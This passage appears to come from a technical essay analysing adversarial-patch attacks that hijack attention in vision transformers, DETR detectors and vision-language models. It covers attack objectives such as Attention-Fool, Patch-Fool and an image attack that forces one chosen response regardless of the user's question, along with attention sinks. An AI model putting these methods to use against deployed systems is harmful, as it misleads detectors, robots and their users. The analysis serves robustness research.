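The usual method of making an adversarial patch rewards only a wrong output. It follows the gradient, which gives the change in the model's error for a tiny change in each pixel. A pixel can affect a head's output through the attention weights or through the content that the values pass on. With $A$ for the matrix of weights and $X$ for the tokens, the product rule separates the two:

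$$\nabla(AX) = (\nabla A)\,X + A\,(\nabla X).$$

Lovisotto and colleagues found that the first term, the effect through the weights, was typically about 20 times smaller than the second in ViTs, DeiTs and the inner layers of DETR's encoder. A gradient-based attack therefore works mostly on the patch's content and treats the attention weights almost as constants.

They attribute the imbalance to softmax. When a token's score rises slightly, its weight $a$ changes at the rate $a(1-a)$. That rate is 0.25 for a token with half the attention, but about 0.01 for one with 99% and 0.0001 for one with 0.01%. Once a query gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes in score barely move the weights, even if a large change would reverse them. When a patch starts with almost no weight, the head also multiplies its value by that tiny weight.

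The team's attack, Attention-Fool, adds a reward for the patch's score before softmax, averaged over all queries. This reward's gradient with respect to the score doesn't depend on the patch's attention weight, so the attack still has a direction to follow when that weight is close to zero. Another version rewards only the score with the query of the class token, an extra token whose final state gives a vision transformer's answer. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defences, calls it an "attention hijack" when a patch inflates the attention on its own token and so steers the class token.

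In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar attack at about the same time, but it rewards the patch's attention weight after softmax. The attention reward helped little. On DeiT-B it lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%, and only with a method that kept it from conflicting with the reward for a wrong label. Simply adding the two rewards left accuracy at 63.5%. When Lovisotto and colleagues tried the Patch-Fool reward in their own set-up, ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% when the attack had no attention reward.

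A later experiment supports the choice of scoring before softmax. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR with faint changes across the whole image instead of a patch, aiming to flatten the encoder's attention. DETR's mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy from 0 to 100, fell from 42.1 to 0.97 when they set the target before softmax and to 7.96 when they set it after. With a second target, which reversed the order of the attention scores, it fell to 1.28 before softmax and 7.45 after.

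Across 100 images, however, Lovisotto and colleagues found much larger ratios in the last layer of their classifiers: 0.10 in DeiT-B, 0.25 in ViT-B and 0.47 in the smaller ViT-S. In the first layer of DETR's encoder, where they aimed their attack, the ratio was about 0.2, so small gradients are unlikely to be the only reason that an attention reward helped there.

### What the patches did

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They put a patch in the top left corner of each picture, exactly covering one of the model's squares. The patch took up 0.5% of a standard picture and 0.17% of a picture in the larger format, marked "384" in the table. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model still classified correctly. The attention term is the version that targets the class token, and the "stronger search" is a better-performing variant of the same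 gradient method.

| Model | No patch | Wrong-label reward only | With attention term | Stronger search, wrong-label reward only | Stronger search with attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The best-known of these results is the fall from 13.5% to 2.6% on ViT-B. But the stronger search reached 3.1% without any attention term, so ordinary attacks fell short partly because their search was weaker. Adding the term to the stronger search still helped, a lot on the ViT models but only slightly on the DeiT models. It gave no consistent benefit when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. That might be because a specific label depends more on the content that the patch passes on, though Lovisotto and colleagues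 suggest that the two rewards may need different weighting.

The DETR experiment used 100 images and a patch covering less than 0.64% of each, placed away from most of the objects. The attack aimed to make DETR miss objects, and the experiment excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch. Without a patch, a DETR model built on ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network, had a mean average precision of 54.4. A patch optimized only to cause missed detections reduced it to 31.8. A patch optimized only to draw attention, without regard to the model's output, reduced it to 2.1.

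With the shallower ResNet-50, the difference was much smaller. The output reward lowered precision from 53.0 to 34.9, the attention reward to 29.5, and the two together to 21.0. With a smaller patch, the attention reward alone lowered precision no more than the output reward did on this model, and less on another ResNet-50 version. Capture can reduce precision to 2.1 in a susceptible model, but other DETR models were less susceptible.

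Another test traced the damage to a single token. DETR's convolutional network spreads a patch's effect over several neighbouring tokens, and the attack targets one of them. Lovisotto and colleagues replaced only that token with the one from the clean picture. On the ResNet-101 model, precision recovered from 2.1 to 50.7. The same replacement raised precision only from 31.8 to 33.4 against the patch optimized to cause missed detections. The encoder computes both a key and a value from the replaced token, so the test cannot separate displacement from injection.

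All of this concerns self-attention among image tokens. In DETR, the attack targeted the encoder's self-attention, not the decoder's cross-attention. Lovisotto and colleagues thought extending the attack to cross-attention would be straightforward but did not test it.

### Adversarial squares and damaged squares

If an unusual-looking region were enough to capture attention, random damage to a picture should capture it too. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared random damage with patches designed to fool a model. They trained DeiT-small and the convolutional network ResNet50 with the same recipe, because differences in training alone can change how easily a patch fools a model. They then measured how often each model misclassified altered versions of pictures that both had originally classified correctly.

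One adversarial square out of 196 fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time and ResNet50 30.6%. With two squares, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. DeiT-small was the more robust model against natural corruption, which covered 15 types of damage at their highest severity. A few corrupted squares hardly affected either model. With 32 corrupted squares, DeiT-small failed on 1.8% of pictures and ResNet50 on 3.7%. With 96, they failed on 7.4% and 18.2%.

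Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention. In their attention maps, DeiT gives less weight to corrupted squares that cover the main object, while adversarial squares draw attention. The attack was optimized only to produce a wrong label, so an ordinary attack can capture some attention without being designed to. The maps don't establish how much attention it captures. By a gradient-based measure, an adversarial square covering 0.5% of the picture accounted for 2.0% of DeiT-small's sensitivity to its input, compared with 0.4% for ResNet50. That is four times the square's share of the area, but most of the sensitivity is still elsewhere. Gradients and attention weights are different quantities, so the figure neither contradicts nor establishes the team's statement that the attacked square takes nearly all the weight.

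Comparisons between architectures give better evidence that attention matters. MLP-Mixer cuts pictures into squares, as a vision transformer does, but has no attention. A patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet50, so cutting pictures into squares does not by itself explain DeiT's weakness. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks.

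*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same order in models that label every pixel. Yuan and colleagues put a patch in one corner of the image and measured how much the model's output overlapped with a labelling chosen by the attacker. The overlap was 6% for a model without attention, 29% for one with local attention and 75% for one with global attention. Adding a global attention layer to a convolutional network also made it much more vulnerable. They attribute the pattern to global attention giving every position a direct route to the patch. A patch could use that route without having the highest score, so these results are consistent with premise 2 but don't prove it.

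The size of the change to the pixels also matters. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, one square with unrestricted changes left DeiT-small with 6% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24%. When they limited each pixel to a faint change, DeiT-small had 67% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 51%. DeiT-small was also no longer at a disadvantage when they spread a fixed number of changed pixels over the whole picture instead of concentrating them in one square. This would be expected if the attack has to move a single key a long way. However, Gu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny more vulnerable than ResNet18 even to a faint patch, with fooling rates of 11.2% and 2.9%. The two teams trained their models and placed their patches differently. Fu and colleagues put the patch where each network was most sensitive, which probably hurt the convolutional networks more, since position matters more to them.

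### Where one key cannot reach every query

Some later work suggests that treating a head's queries as a single cluster is too simple. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, note that object and background tokens differ greatly, which makes it hard for one patch to attract attention from both. In their attention maps, a patch attracted the most attention from nearby tokens. They therefore placed patches on the objects and rewarded only attention from tokens within the same object.

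They made patches on DETR and tested them on five other detectors. Their full attack cut average precision for finding people by 58 points on average, against 36 for Patch-Fool. Patch-Fool raised attention from object tokens only 1.3 times as much as from background tokens, while the local attack raised it 4.8 times as much. The attacks differ in other ways too, but the result illustrates that premise 2 concerns the queries that matter, and that a patch can attract many others with little effect. The result doesn't overturn the cluster account, because Lovisotto and colleagues had disabled a DETR model with a patch in the corner.

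Wang and colleagues also attacked the decoder, where DETR does use cross-attention. They judged it impractical to raise the patch's share of attention there, because each object query tends to search its own part of the picture. If so, the object queries may not cluster tightly enough for a single key to match them all. They instead rewarded a smaller contribution from the information each object query already carried, which gives more weight to whatever it reads from the image. Adding this term to a basic patch attack raised the average loss of precision from 30 to 34 points, while adding the encoder term raised it to 52. The experiment therefore gives little evidence on whether a patch can capture cross-attention directly.

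The geometry doesn't apply to some newer detectors, which use deformable attention. Each query reads only a few points in the image, and the model computes both the points and their weights from the query alone. There is therefore no key to move towards the queries, and no token that every query is compared with. Jayasundara and colleagues point out that an earlier attack on such models needed two patches, one of which redirected nearby queries to the other.

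Their own attack raises a different objection, because it made DETR fail without any captured token. The attack did the most damage when it aimed for an even spread of attention, which left a precision of 0.97. Moving each query's peak to the token it normally attended to least left 2.48, and random noise of the same strength left 39.9. Disrupting attention may be enough to make a detector fail, whether or not one region scores highest. But the attack also altered the image features from which the model computes its values, so disrupted attention may not account for all of the damage.

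### What makes a region salient

Here, a region is salient to a query if its keys score higher with that query than other tokens' keys do. Salience therefore depends on both the region and the query, and it can differ between heads, layers and models. Papers on these attacks often call a patch salient, which suggests that it stands out to the eye, but this definition concerns only attention scores.

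A region can be conspicuous to people without scoring high. The squares that Gu and colleagues corrupted were often plain to see, yet DeiT gave them less weight. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) tested five families of vision transformer on pictures in which one item differed from the rest. People notice such an item at once, but the attention modules generally gave more weight to the other items or the background. The paper's explanation is that attention groups tokens with similar features, so an item unlike everything around it has little to match.

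A patch can match a query without resembling it, because the model learns the query and key matrices separately. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that early layers in many vision transformers attend more to similar tokens, but they note that attending to dissimilar ones can supply useful context. A patch might therefore match a query because the head has learned to pair their features, even if the patch looks nothing like the place the query comes from.

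Gu and colleagues showed this most clearly by shifting a finished patch on DeiT-tiny. When they moved it 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered the next square in the model's grid, it still fooled the model in up to 29% of cases. When they moved it one pixel, the rate was under 3%. A person would barely notice the one-pixel shift, but it divides the pattern differently among the squares and so changes the keys. Even well-aligned patches hardly worked on other pictures or other models, so a patch that is salient in one picture may not be salient in another.

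## Which tokens lose weight: image regions, instructions or idle tokens

Premise 3 is that when a patch gains weight, the tokens with the evidence lose enough weight to matter. The layout determines which tokens share the softmax, and therefore which other tokens could lose weight.

### The same patch in two layouts

Suppose that, for one query, the exponentials of the scores add up to 3 for the evidence and 7 for the rest of the image. In a cross-attention layer that covers only the image, adding a patch with a total of 15 raises the softmax denominator from 10 to 25. In a joint self-attention layer, where the softmax also covers an instruction with a total of 10 and a text sink with a total of 80, the same patch raises the denominator from 100 to 115.

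| Tokens | Cross-attention, before | Cross-attention, after | Joint, before | Joint, after | Joint, after, rescaled over the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.60 |
| Evidence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| Rest of image | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.061 | 0.28 |
| Instruction | – | – | 0.10 | 0.087 | – |
| Text sink | – | – | 0.80 | 0.696 | – |

The evidence loses 60% of its weight in the cross-attention layer but only 13% in the joint one, where about 10 of the 13 percentage points the patch gains come from the sink. The patch would have to score 2.3 higher to take 60% of the joint softmax, and the evidence would then lose 60% of its weight there too. The last column shows the joint weights divided by the image's total. These rescaled weights match the cross-attention result exactly, so the two cases can't be told apart from them alone.

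### What the patch competes with

A sink with 80% of the weight is realistic. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured attention on 1,000 image-text pairs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open vision-language model with joint self-attention. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but after the first two layers the system prompt (fixed text that precedes the user's input) received 85% of the attention. The image, the instruction and the model's earlier output shared the remaining 15%.

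Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten vision-language models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. In the seven whose layers all attend to the whole sequence, a single text token took between 49% and 77% of the attention from the question.

The balance also changes with depth, model and task. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has many more image tokens than text tokens, *Look on Demand* (2026) found that the image received more total attention than the text only in the early layers. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) gave models worked examples made of pictures and text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended more to the text of the examples than to the pictures at every layer, while Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers dominated by text and layers dominated by images. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision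 Language Training* (2026) reports that attention to image tokens drops sharply in deep layers when a model interprets a picture but stays high when it generates one. A patch with the same score advantage over the rest of the image could therefore take very different shares of total attention.

A model's own earlier output takes more of its attention as the answer gets longer. *RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits the attention of each new word between the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer so far. In Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image's share fell during the answer while the share of the answer's earlier words rose. The paper shows this on only one mathematics problem and one text-reading task, but it cites several other teams that saw the same trend. Late in a long answer, more of the weight that a patch gains would therefore come from the model's own words.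 This should matter much less in OpenVLA, which writes only seven tokens per action.

### When only a sink loses

If the other scores stay fixed when the patch appears, the evidence always loses attention weight. In the earlier example, it fell from 5% to 2.5% while a sink fell from 80% to 40%. For the evidence to keep its 5%, the sink's score would have to fall by about 1 when the patch appeared. The sink would then drop from 80% to 30% and supply all the weight the patch gained. A patch might cause this by altering the query in a later layer, but softmax doesn't guarantee it.

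Averaging over heads can make a patch appear to take weight almost entirely from a sink, even when all other scores stay fixed. Suppose one head puts 95% of its weight on a sink and 1% on the evidence, and a second head puts 40% on each. A patch takes 60% of the weight in the first head and none in the second. On average, the patch gains 30 percentage points, the sink loses 28.5 and the evidence loses only 0.3, because most of the evidence's weight was in the second head, which the patch did not affect.

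Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this, with no attacker involved. They studied image tokens that lie outside the object in question but receive at least 100 times an even share of the attention on the image. In four of the models with full attention, these visual sinks received between a quarter and three quarters of the attention on the image. Their keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. The researchers moved the visual sinks' keys to a typical position along that direction, without directly changing any queries or values. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention on the target object did not change. Most of the visual sinks' weight had therefore come from the text sink.

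Much of this is because some heads attend mainly to visual sinks and others attend more to the target. Heads that gave about 80% of their image attention to sinks gave the target less than an even share, while heads that gave the sinks less than half often gave the target 10 to 30 times an even share. Premise 3 therefore fails for these naturally occurring sinks, even though they look like severe capture on an attention map. An attacker's patch may behave differently, because the attacker can target the heads that attend to the evidence.

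Zhang and colleagues also created new sinks by giving eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key. These tokens then took 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. That percentage doesn't measure how much they took from the text sink, but the softmax formula gives a rough estimate. If the text sink held 70% of a head's weight and each copy scored exactly the same, the eight copies would together hold about 85%. Every other token, including the text sink and the evidence, would fall to about 15% of its former weight, though the evidence may have had little weight in that head to begin with.

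In Google's Gemma-4 models, by contrast, most layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. When the prompt contains a large image, the question tokens cannot attend to the text sink in those layers, and the image receives 51% to 60% of their attention. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share fell to between 14% and 19%, and the text before the image received 37% to 49%. Shrinking the image also made it coarser, which may explain part of the change, but the result suggests that the image tokens had taken weight that would otherwise have gone to text.

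### What a rescaled map hides

Let $I$ be the total weight on the image and $p$ the patch's weight. Many attention maps show the rescaled share

$$\hat p = \frac{p}{I}.$$

This share and the patch's actual weight can move in opposite directions. If $I$ falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while $p$ falls from 0.08 to 0.06, the share rises from 40% to 60%. A heat map of the image would show the patch capturing attention even though it has lost a quarter of its weight.

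When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image for the smallest Gemma-4 model, the weight on the strongest image token fell from 0.21 to 0.07, but its share of the attention on the image fell only from 37% to 35%.

Lu and colleagues base their Patch Attention Dominance objective on a measure for OpenVLA that is a rescaled share of this kind. Yin and Zhang's formula also leaves out the instruction. Neither can show whether the instruction or a sink lost weight, so neither can establish premise 3 for a robot model that uses joint self-attention.

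In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) used faint image changes to steer a vision-language model's description of a picture. They changed the tenth of the image that received the most attention. This region lost weight, whereas a hijacking region gains it, so the study can test whether the other tokens gain weight in proportion to what they already had. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, across 1,000 image-text pairs, the region's average weight per token fell by half. If the other tokens' scores had stayed fixed, softmax would have raised the weights of all the other image tokens by the same factor, about 1.32 on these averages. The next most attended tenth rose by a factor of 1.43 and the remaining image tokens by 1.28. Proportional redistribution is therefore a fair first approximation here,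 but some of the other tokens' scores or the query must have changed too.

However, Kwak and colleagues rescaled the weights to sum to one over the image, so their measurement misses any weight that moved to text. In the same model, Zhang and colleagues found that the text sink alone held 57% of the question's attention, averaged over the layers they probed. Kwak and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.41 between the predicted and actual average change outside the attacked region. That number is hard to interpret because, if both maps sum to one over the image, the two averages are equal by definition and the correlation should be exactly 1.

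*Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the total weight on the image and the object's share within it as separate quantities. Leng and colleagues use a four-way split that always sums to one, so a gain for one group means a loss elsewhere. To test premise 3, a patch study would need to apply such a split to each head, dividing the image into patch, evidence and background, and counting sinks separately from the instruction.

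### When the question loses weight

A patch could also make a model fail by taking attention weight from the instruction. *Attention Hijacking* provides the clearest evidence that competition between image and text matters. Its attack makes faint changes to the whole image so that the model gives one chosen response whatever the user asks.

The study first ran an ordinary attack that rewards only the chosen response. As the attack progressed, a few heads in the middle layers began to give more weight to image tokens than to text tokens. Those heads kept this pattern when the altered image still worked with a new question and lost it when the image failed. The full attack therefore also rewards a high ratio of average weight per image token to average weight per text token.

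The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model's response matched the chosen one exactly. "Unrelated" means a question that had nothing to do with the picture.

| Model | Ordinary attack, same question | Ordinary attack, unrelated question | Full attack, same question | Full attack, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 23.8 | 98.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8 | 3.5 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
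| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8 | 1.6 | 88.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4 | 29.6 | 98.0 | 64.5 |

The two attacks differ in more than the attention term, so removing only that term tests its effect better than comparing the attacks. On InternVL-2.5, with one chosen response, removing the term left the success rate at 100% on the original question but lowered it from 99.6% to 14.0% on unrelated questions. The term contributed little to producing the response, but it greatly helped the response persist across questions. Images made for InternVL-2.5 rarely worked on the other models.

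The paper explains the persistence with a bound. Let $\Delta(q)$ be the lead of the desired next word over its closest rival when the user asks question $q$. For a new question $q'$, the bound is approximately

$$|\Delta(q') - \Delta(q)| \le C \sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on text token $j$ and $C$ is a constant. The less weight the text receives, the less a change of wording can alter the response. The bound counts only what the new word reads directly from the question, but earlier output can carry information about the question too.

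The attack's measurements do not show where the image's extra weight came from. They compare the average weight per image token with the average per question token, and an image usually has far more tokens than a question. With 256 image tokens and 16 question tokens, equal averages give the image 16 times as much total weight. The ratio of the two averages also leaves out sinks, so it could rise because the image took weight from a sink and none from the question.

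One alternative objective pushed the weights towards an even spread over the image, with none on the text. With it, the attack succeeded on only 20% of unrelated questions, barely better than with no attention term. Taking weight from the text is therefore not enough, though requiring an even spread may have interfered with the attack in other ways.

The text-centred version reverses the roles by altering text appended to the question and rewarding a high ratio of text weight to image weight. The response persisted with 98% of unrelated pictures. But the ordinary attack, which has no attention term, already achieved 91%, probably because text tends to hold much of the weight from the start.

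Other work suggests that weight on the question matters even without an attacker. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, studied the tendency of LLaVA-1.5-7B to answer "yes" regardless of the picture. In the last quarter of the layers, they moved all the weight on the system tokens to another group of tokens. Moving it to the question helped more than moving it to the image on five of six benchmarks. Removing the weight without reassigning it changed little. In those layers, a patch would probably do little harm by displacing weight from system tokens alone, but might do more by displacing it from the question.

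When question tokens lose attention weight, visual evidence can be lost too. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) estimated how much information about the answer the image tokens and question tokens each carried in two LLaVA models. The information found only in the image tokens was greatest in the first layers. By the final layer, about 82% of the predictive information was only in the question tokens. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the question tokens absorbing the necessary visual information early on.

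To test that interpretation, they used an attention knockout, which blocks chosen links between queries and keys before the softmax. They expected that blocking the question tokens from attending to the image would leave more information in the image tokens. All the predicted shifts appeared in two of six tasks, spatial relations and logical selection, and two others barely changed. The results only partly support the interpretation, but the evidence set $E$ in premise 3 still cannot always be limited to image tokens. In later layers it may include words of the instruction, and a patch that took no weight from the mug's image tokens could still take it from instruction tokens that already carry information about the mug.

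### Models with true cross-attention

Premise 3 should be easier to satisfy in the cross-attention layers of Flamingo or MOSS-VL, where the softmax covers only the image. However, none of the attack studies described so far tests a small patch on such a vision-language model. The nearest attempt is on DETR's decoder, where Wang and colleagues judged it impractical to raise the patch's share of attention directly.

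Image generators that receive their text prompt through cross-attention reverse this arrangement, with the image supplying the queries and the words supplying the keys. Because the words compete with one another for weight in that softmax, a word could capture attention but an image region cannot.

Even when only image tokens compete for attention, the evidence does not necessarily lose the most weight. A head that needs nothing from the image may learn to put its weight on an idle image token, as language models do with a text sink. There is a partial parallel in Gemma-4's windowed layers, where a few image tokens take most of the attention on the image when the text sink is out of reach. If cross-attention models develop similar tokens, a patch could take most of its weight from them and little from the evidence.

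## Attention weight and what it carries

Premise 4 claims that less weight on the evidence means less of it in the output, and that the model does not hold the same evidence elsewhere. The first claim follows almost directly from how attention works. A token contributes its weight times its value, so halving the weight halves the contribution if the value stays the same. Whether the loss matters depends on what the patch adds in its place and on what the model has already read.

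### Displacement and injection in one head

As derived earlier, a patch with a share $p$ of the attention leaves a head with the output

$$o = (1-p)\,r + p\,v_P,$$

where $v_P$ is the patch's average value and $r$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If $r$ is fixed, displacement can only shorten the original output, whereas injection can also turn it in a new direction.

Suppose a head's output has two entries, evidence that the mug is on the left and evidence that it is on the right, and the robot reaches towards the larger. Without a sticker, the output is (6, 2). Two stickers, tried one at a time, each take 80% of the attention, so an attention map would look the same for both. The first has a value of (0, 0), which leaves an output of (1.2, 0.4), weaker evidence that still favours the left by three to one. The second has a value of (0, 10), which gives an output of (1.2,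 8.4), and the robot reaches to the right.

Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, so the next layer also receives what the token already held. Earlier evidence stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so when a head is captured, the token loses only what that head would have added. The table continues the example for two tokens. One received the mug's position in an earlier layer and holds (4, 1). The other did not and holds (0, 3), which leans slightly to the wrong side.

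| | Head's output | Total for the token holding (4, 1) | Total for the token holding (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker | (6, 2) | (10, 3), left | (6, 5), left |
| Sticker with value (0, 0) | (1.2, 0.4) | (5.2, 1.4), left | (1.2, 3.4), right |
| Sticker with value (0, 10) | (1.2, 8.4) | (5.2, 9.4), right | (1.2, 11.4), right |

The empty sticker causes a failure where this head was the only source of the evidence, but does no harm where the evidence arrived earlier. The sticker with misleading content causes a failure in both cases. Restoring the evidence's full weight would not help the first token if the sticker's contribution remained, because the total would be (10, 11), which still points right.

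The bypass probably matters in practice. Wu and colleagues found that question tokens take in much of the visual information in early layers, which suggests that capture in a late layer would often happen after the evidence had reached those tokens. The bypass does not protect against a patch that also captures attention in the early layers.

### Weighting attention by the size of the value

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a simple example of how attention weights can be misleading. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the one a token with a weight of 1 and a value vector of length 1 would contribute.

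Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution,

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the token's value after the head's output matrix. They applied this to BERT, a language model that reads a text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT inserts a separator token, [SEP], after each passage. Heads gave it a lot of weight, but its contribution was small because its vectors were short. Across heads and positions, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector length usually stayed within about 22% of a head's average, so weight is a tolerable guide to contribution for most words and a bad one for exactly the tokens that get the most weight.

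Kobayashi and colleagues found the same in true cross-attention. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they picked the word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they picked the one with the largest contribution. Much of the misleading weight went to the token marking the end of the German sentence, and its vectors were short too.

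Length has a weakness of its own, because long contributions can cancel. An alternative that follows from the algebra is to measure how far each contribution points along the head's output:

$$c_j = \frac{a_j v_j \cdot o}{\lVert o\rVert^2}.$$

These shares sum to one and can be negative. In the example, the empty sticker's share is 0 and the misleading sticker's is 0.93, although both receive 80% of the attention. Neither measure shows whether later layers use the head's output.

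### Sinks, massive activations and registers

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. One criterion in these studies flags any token whose total attention exceeds 1,000 times the average. Su, Zhang and colleagues stress that a token is a sink only if it receives high attention and contributes little.

The tokens that become sinks differ by model. In BERT they are the separator, the classification token and punctuation, which often take more than half of a head's attention. In LLaMA and similar language models, the first token often has the highest weight in 98% of heads, because it is the only token that every other token can attend to. Vision transformers don't limit tokens to attending to earlier ones, and their sinks tend to be patches of plain background.

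Many sinks also have massive activations, meaning that a few entries of their vectors are extremely large, always in the same positions, and nearly constant across inputs. In vision transformers they appear as high-norm tokens, whose vectors are much longer than the rest. One remedy is to add registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Su and colleagues note that registers move the sink from the background patches to tokens that nobody needs to interpret, rather than removing it. Shifting the extreme activations into an extra token after training works about as well as training with registers.

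A sink can contribute little and still be necessary, as the proof discussed earlier showed for one kind of task. The decomposition suggests why language models that process long streams of text fail badly if they discard their first tokens. If a sink with an empty value holds 90% of the weight, the head outputs a tenth of $r$, and removing the sink multiplies that output by ten. In that case the model has learned to rely on displacement, so a region that causes a lot of it is not necessarily harmful.

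### Visual attention sinks

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined image tokens that receive high attention weight for no apparent reason. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, some of the attention went to the same few irrelevant places in the image, whatever word the model was processing. The vectors at those places had massive activations in the same entries as the first text token, which are entries 1415 and 2533 for the model's language component.

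The team turned this into a definition. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries and a fixed set $S$ of sink entries, they computed

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} x_k^2}},$$

and classed a token as a sink if $\phi(x)$ was at least 20. In a vector of 4,096 entries, the width of this model, that means that one entry accounts for about a tenth of the squared length. On 100 questions, the measure split the heavily attended image tokens into two clear groups. About 90.5% of the sinks in one set of photographs lay in the background, but so did 82.9% of all image tokens, so location says little.

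Kang and colleagues tested whether the sinks mattered with an attention knockout, which stopped text tokens from attending to the sinks. They ran the model on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. Blocking the sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it a lot. By the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues introduced, the sinks also contributed much less than other image tokens.

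The knockout tests displacement as well as injection, because blocking a token removes its content and redistributes its weight to the others, which turns $(1-p)\,r + p\,v_P$ into $r$. The answers barely changed, so neither the sinks' content nor their weight can have mattered much on these questions. Kang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the test. Forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the random tokens were redrawn at every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same.

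So high weight on an irrelevant region can be harmless. Kang and colleagues went further and redistributed 60% of the weight on sinks among the other image tokens, in proportion to their existing weight. Their method does this only in heads that give a fair amount of weight to the image and direct most of it to tokens other than sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE and from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, a test of questions about scenes. On MMVP, which uses pairs of pictures that a vision encoder confuses, it improved from 3.3% to 9.3%. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.7 points on POPE, 0.2 on GQA and 3.5 on MMVP. When the team redistributed weight in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers.

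These gains support the claim that some heads do better with more weight on image content. They don't establish that visual sinks had been depriving the rest of the image of attention, because the budget also includes weight from text sinks. For the general benchmarks, a head qualified only if visual sinks held at most a fifth of its attention on the image, so most of the weight that moved probably came from the text.

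Even that may not hold for newer models. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, Zhang and colleagues took weight only from visual sinks and moved it to the rest of the image. Attention on the object in question doubled or tripled, but accuracy stayed flat. Extra weight on the evidence helps little when the model already has the information the task requires. The result doesn't rule out harm when the evidence loses weight, but it counts against the idea that the output closely follows the weight.

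### The same map with opposite effects

Zhang and colleagues also measured what visual sinks contribute in the layer where they are strongest. The table gives the sinks' share of the attention on the image, the length of their contribution relative to the head's whole output, and the cosine between the head's outputs with and without that contribution. A cosine of 1 means the direction is unchanged, and 0 means the two outputs are at right angles.

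| Model | Share of attention on the image | Relative length of contribution | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first three models, the sinks' values were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's. They also pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's value, so they added little that the head was not already getting. The Gemma-4 sinks had values of ordinary length and supplied most of the output. (A relative length above 1 means that other contributions partly cancelled theirs.)

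The contrast is partly due to the first column giving rescaled shares. In the first three models, most of a head's weight goes to text, whereas in these Gemma-4 layers more than half goes to the image. A large change in a head's output can also leave the answer unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of Gemma-4-12B's sinks, accuracy fell only from 68% to 65%, but the edit left most of the sinks' weight in place.

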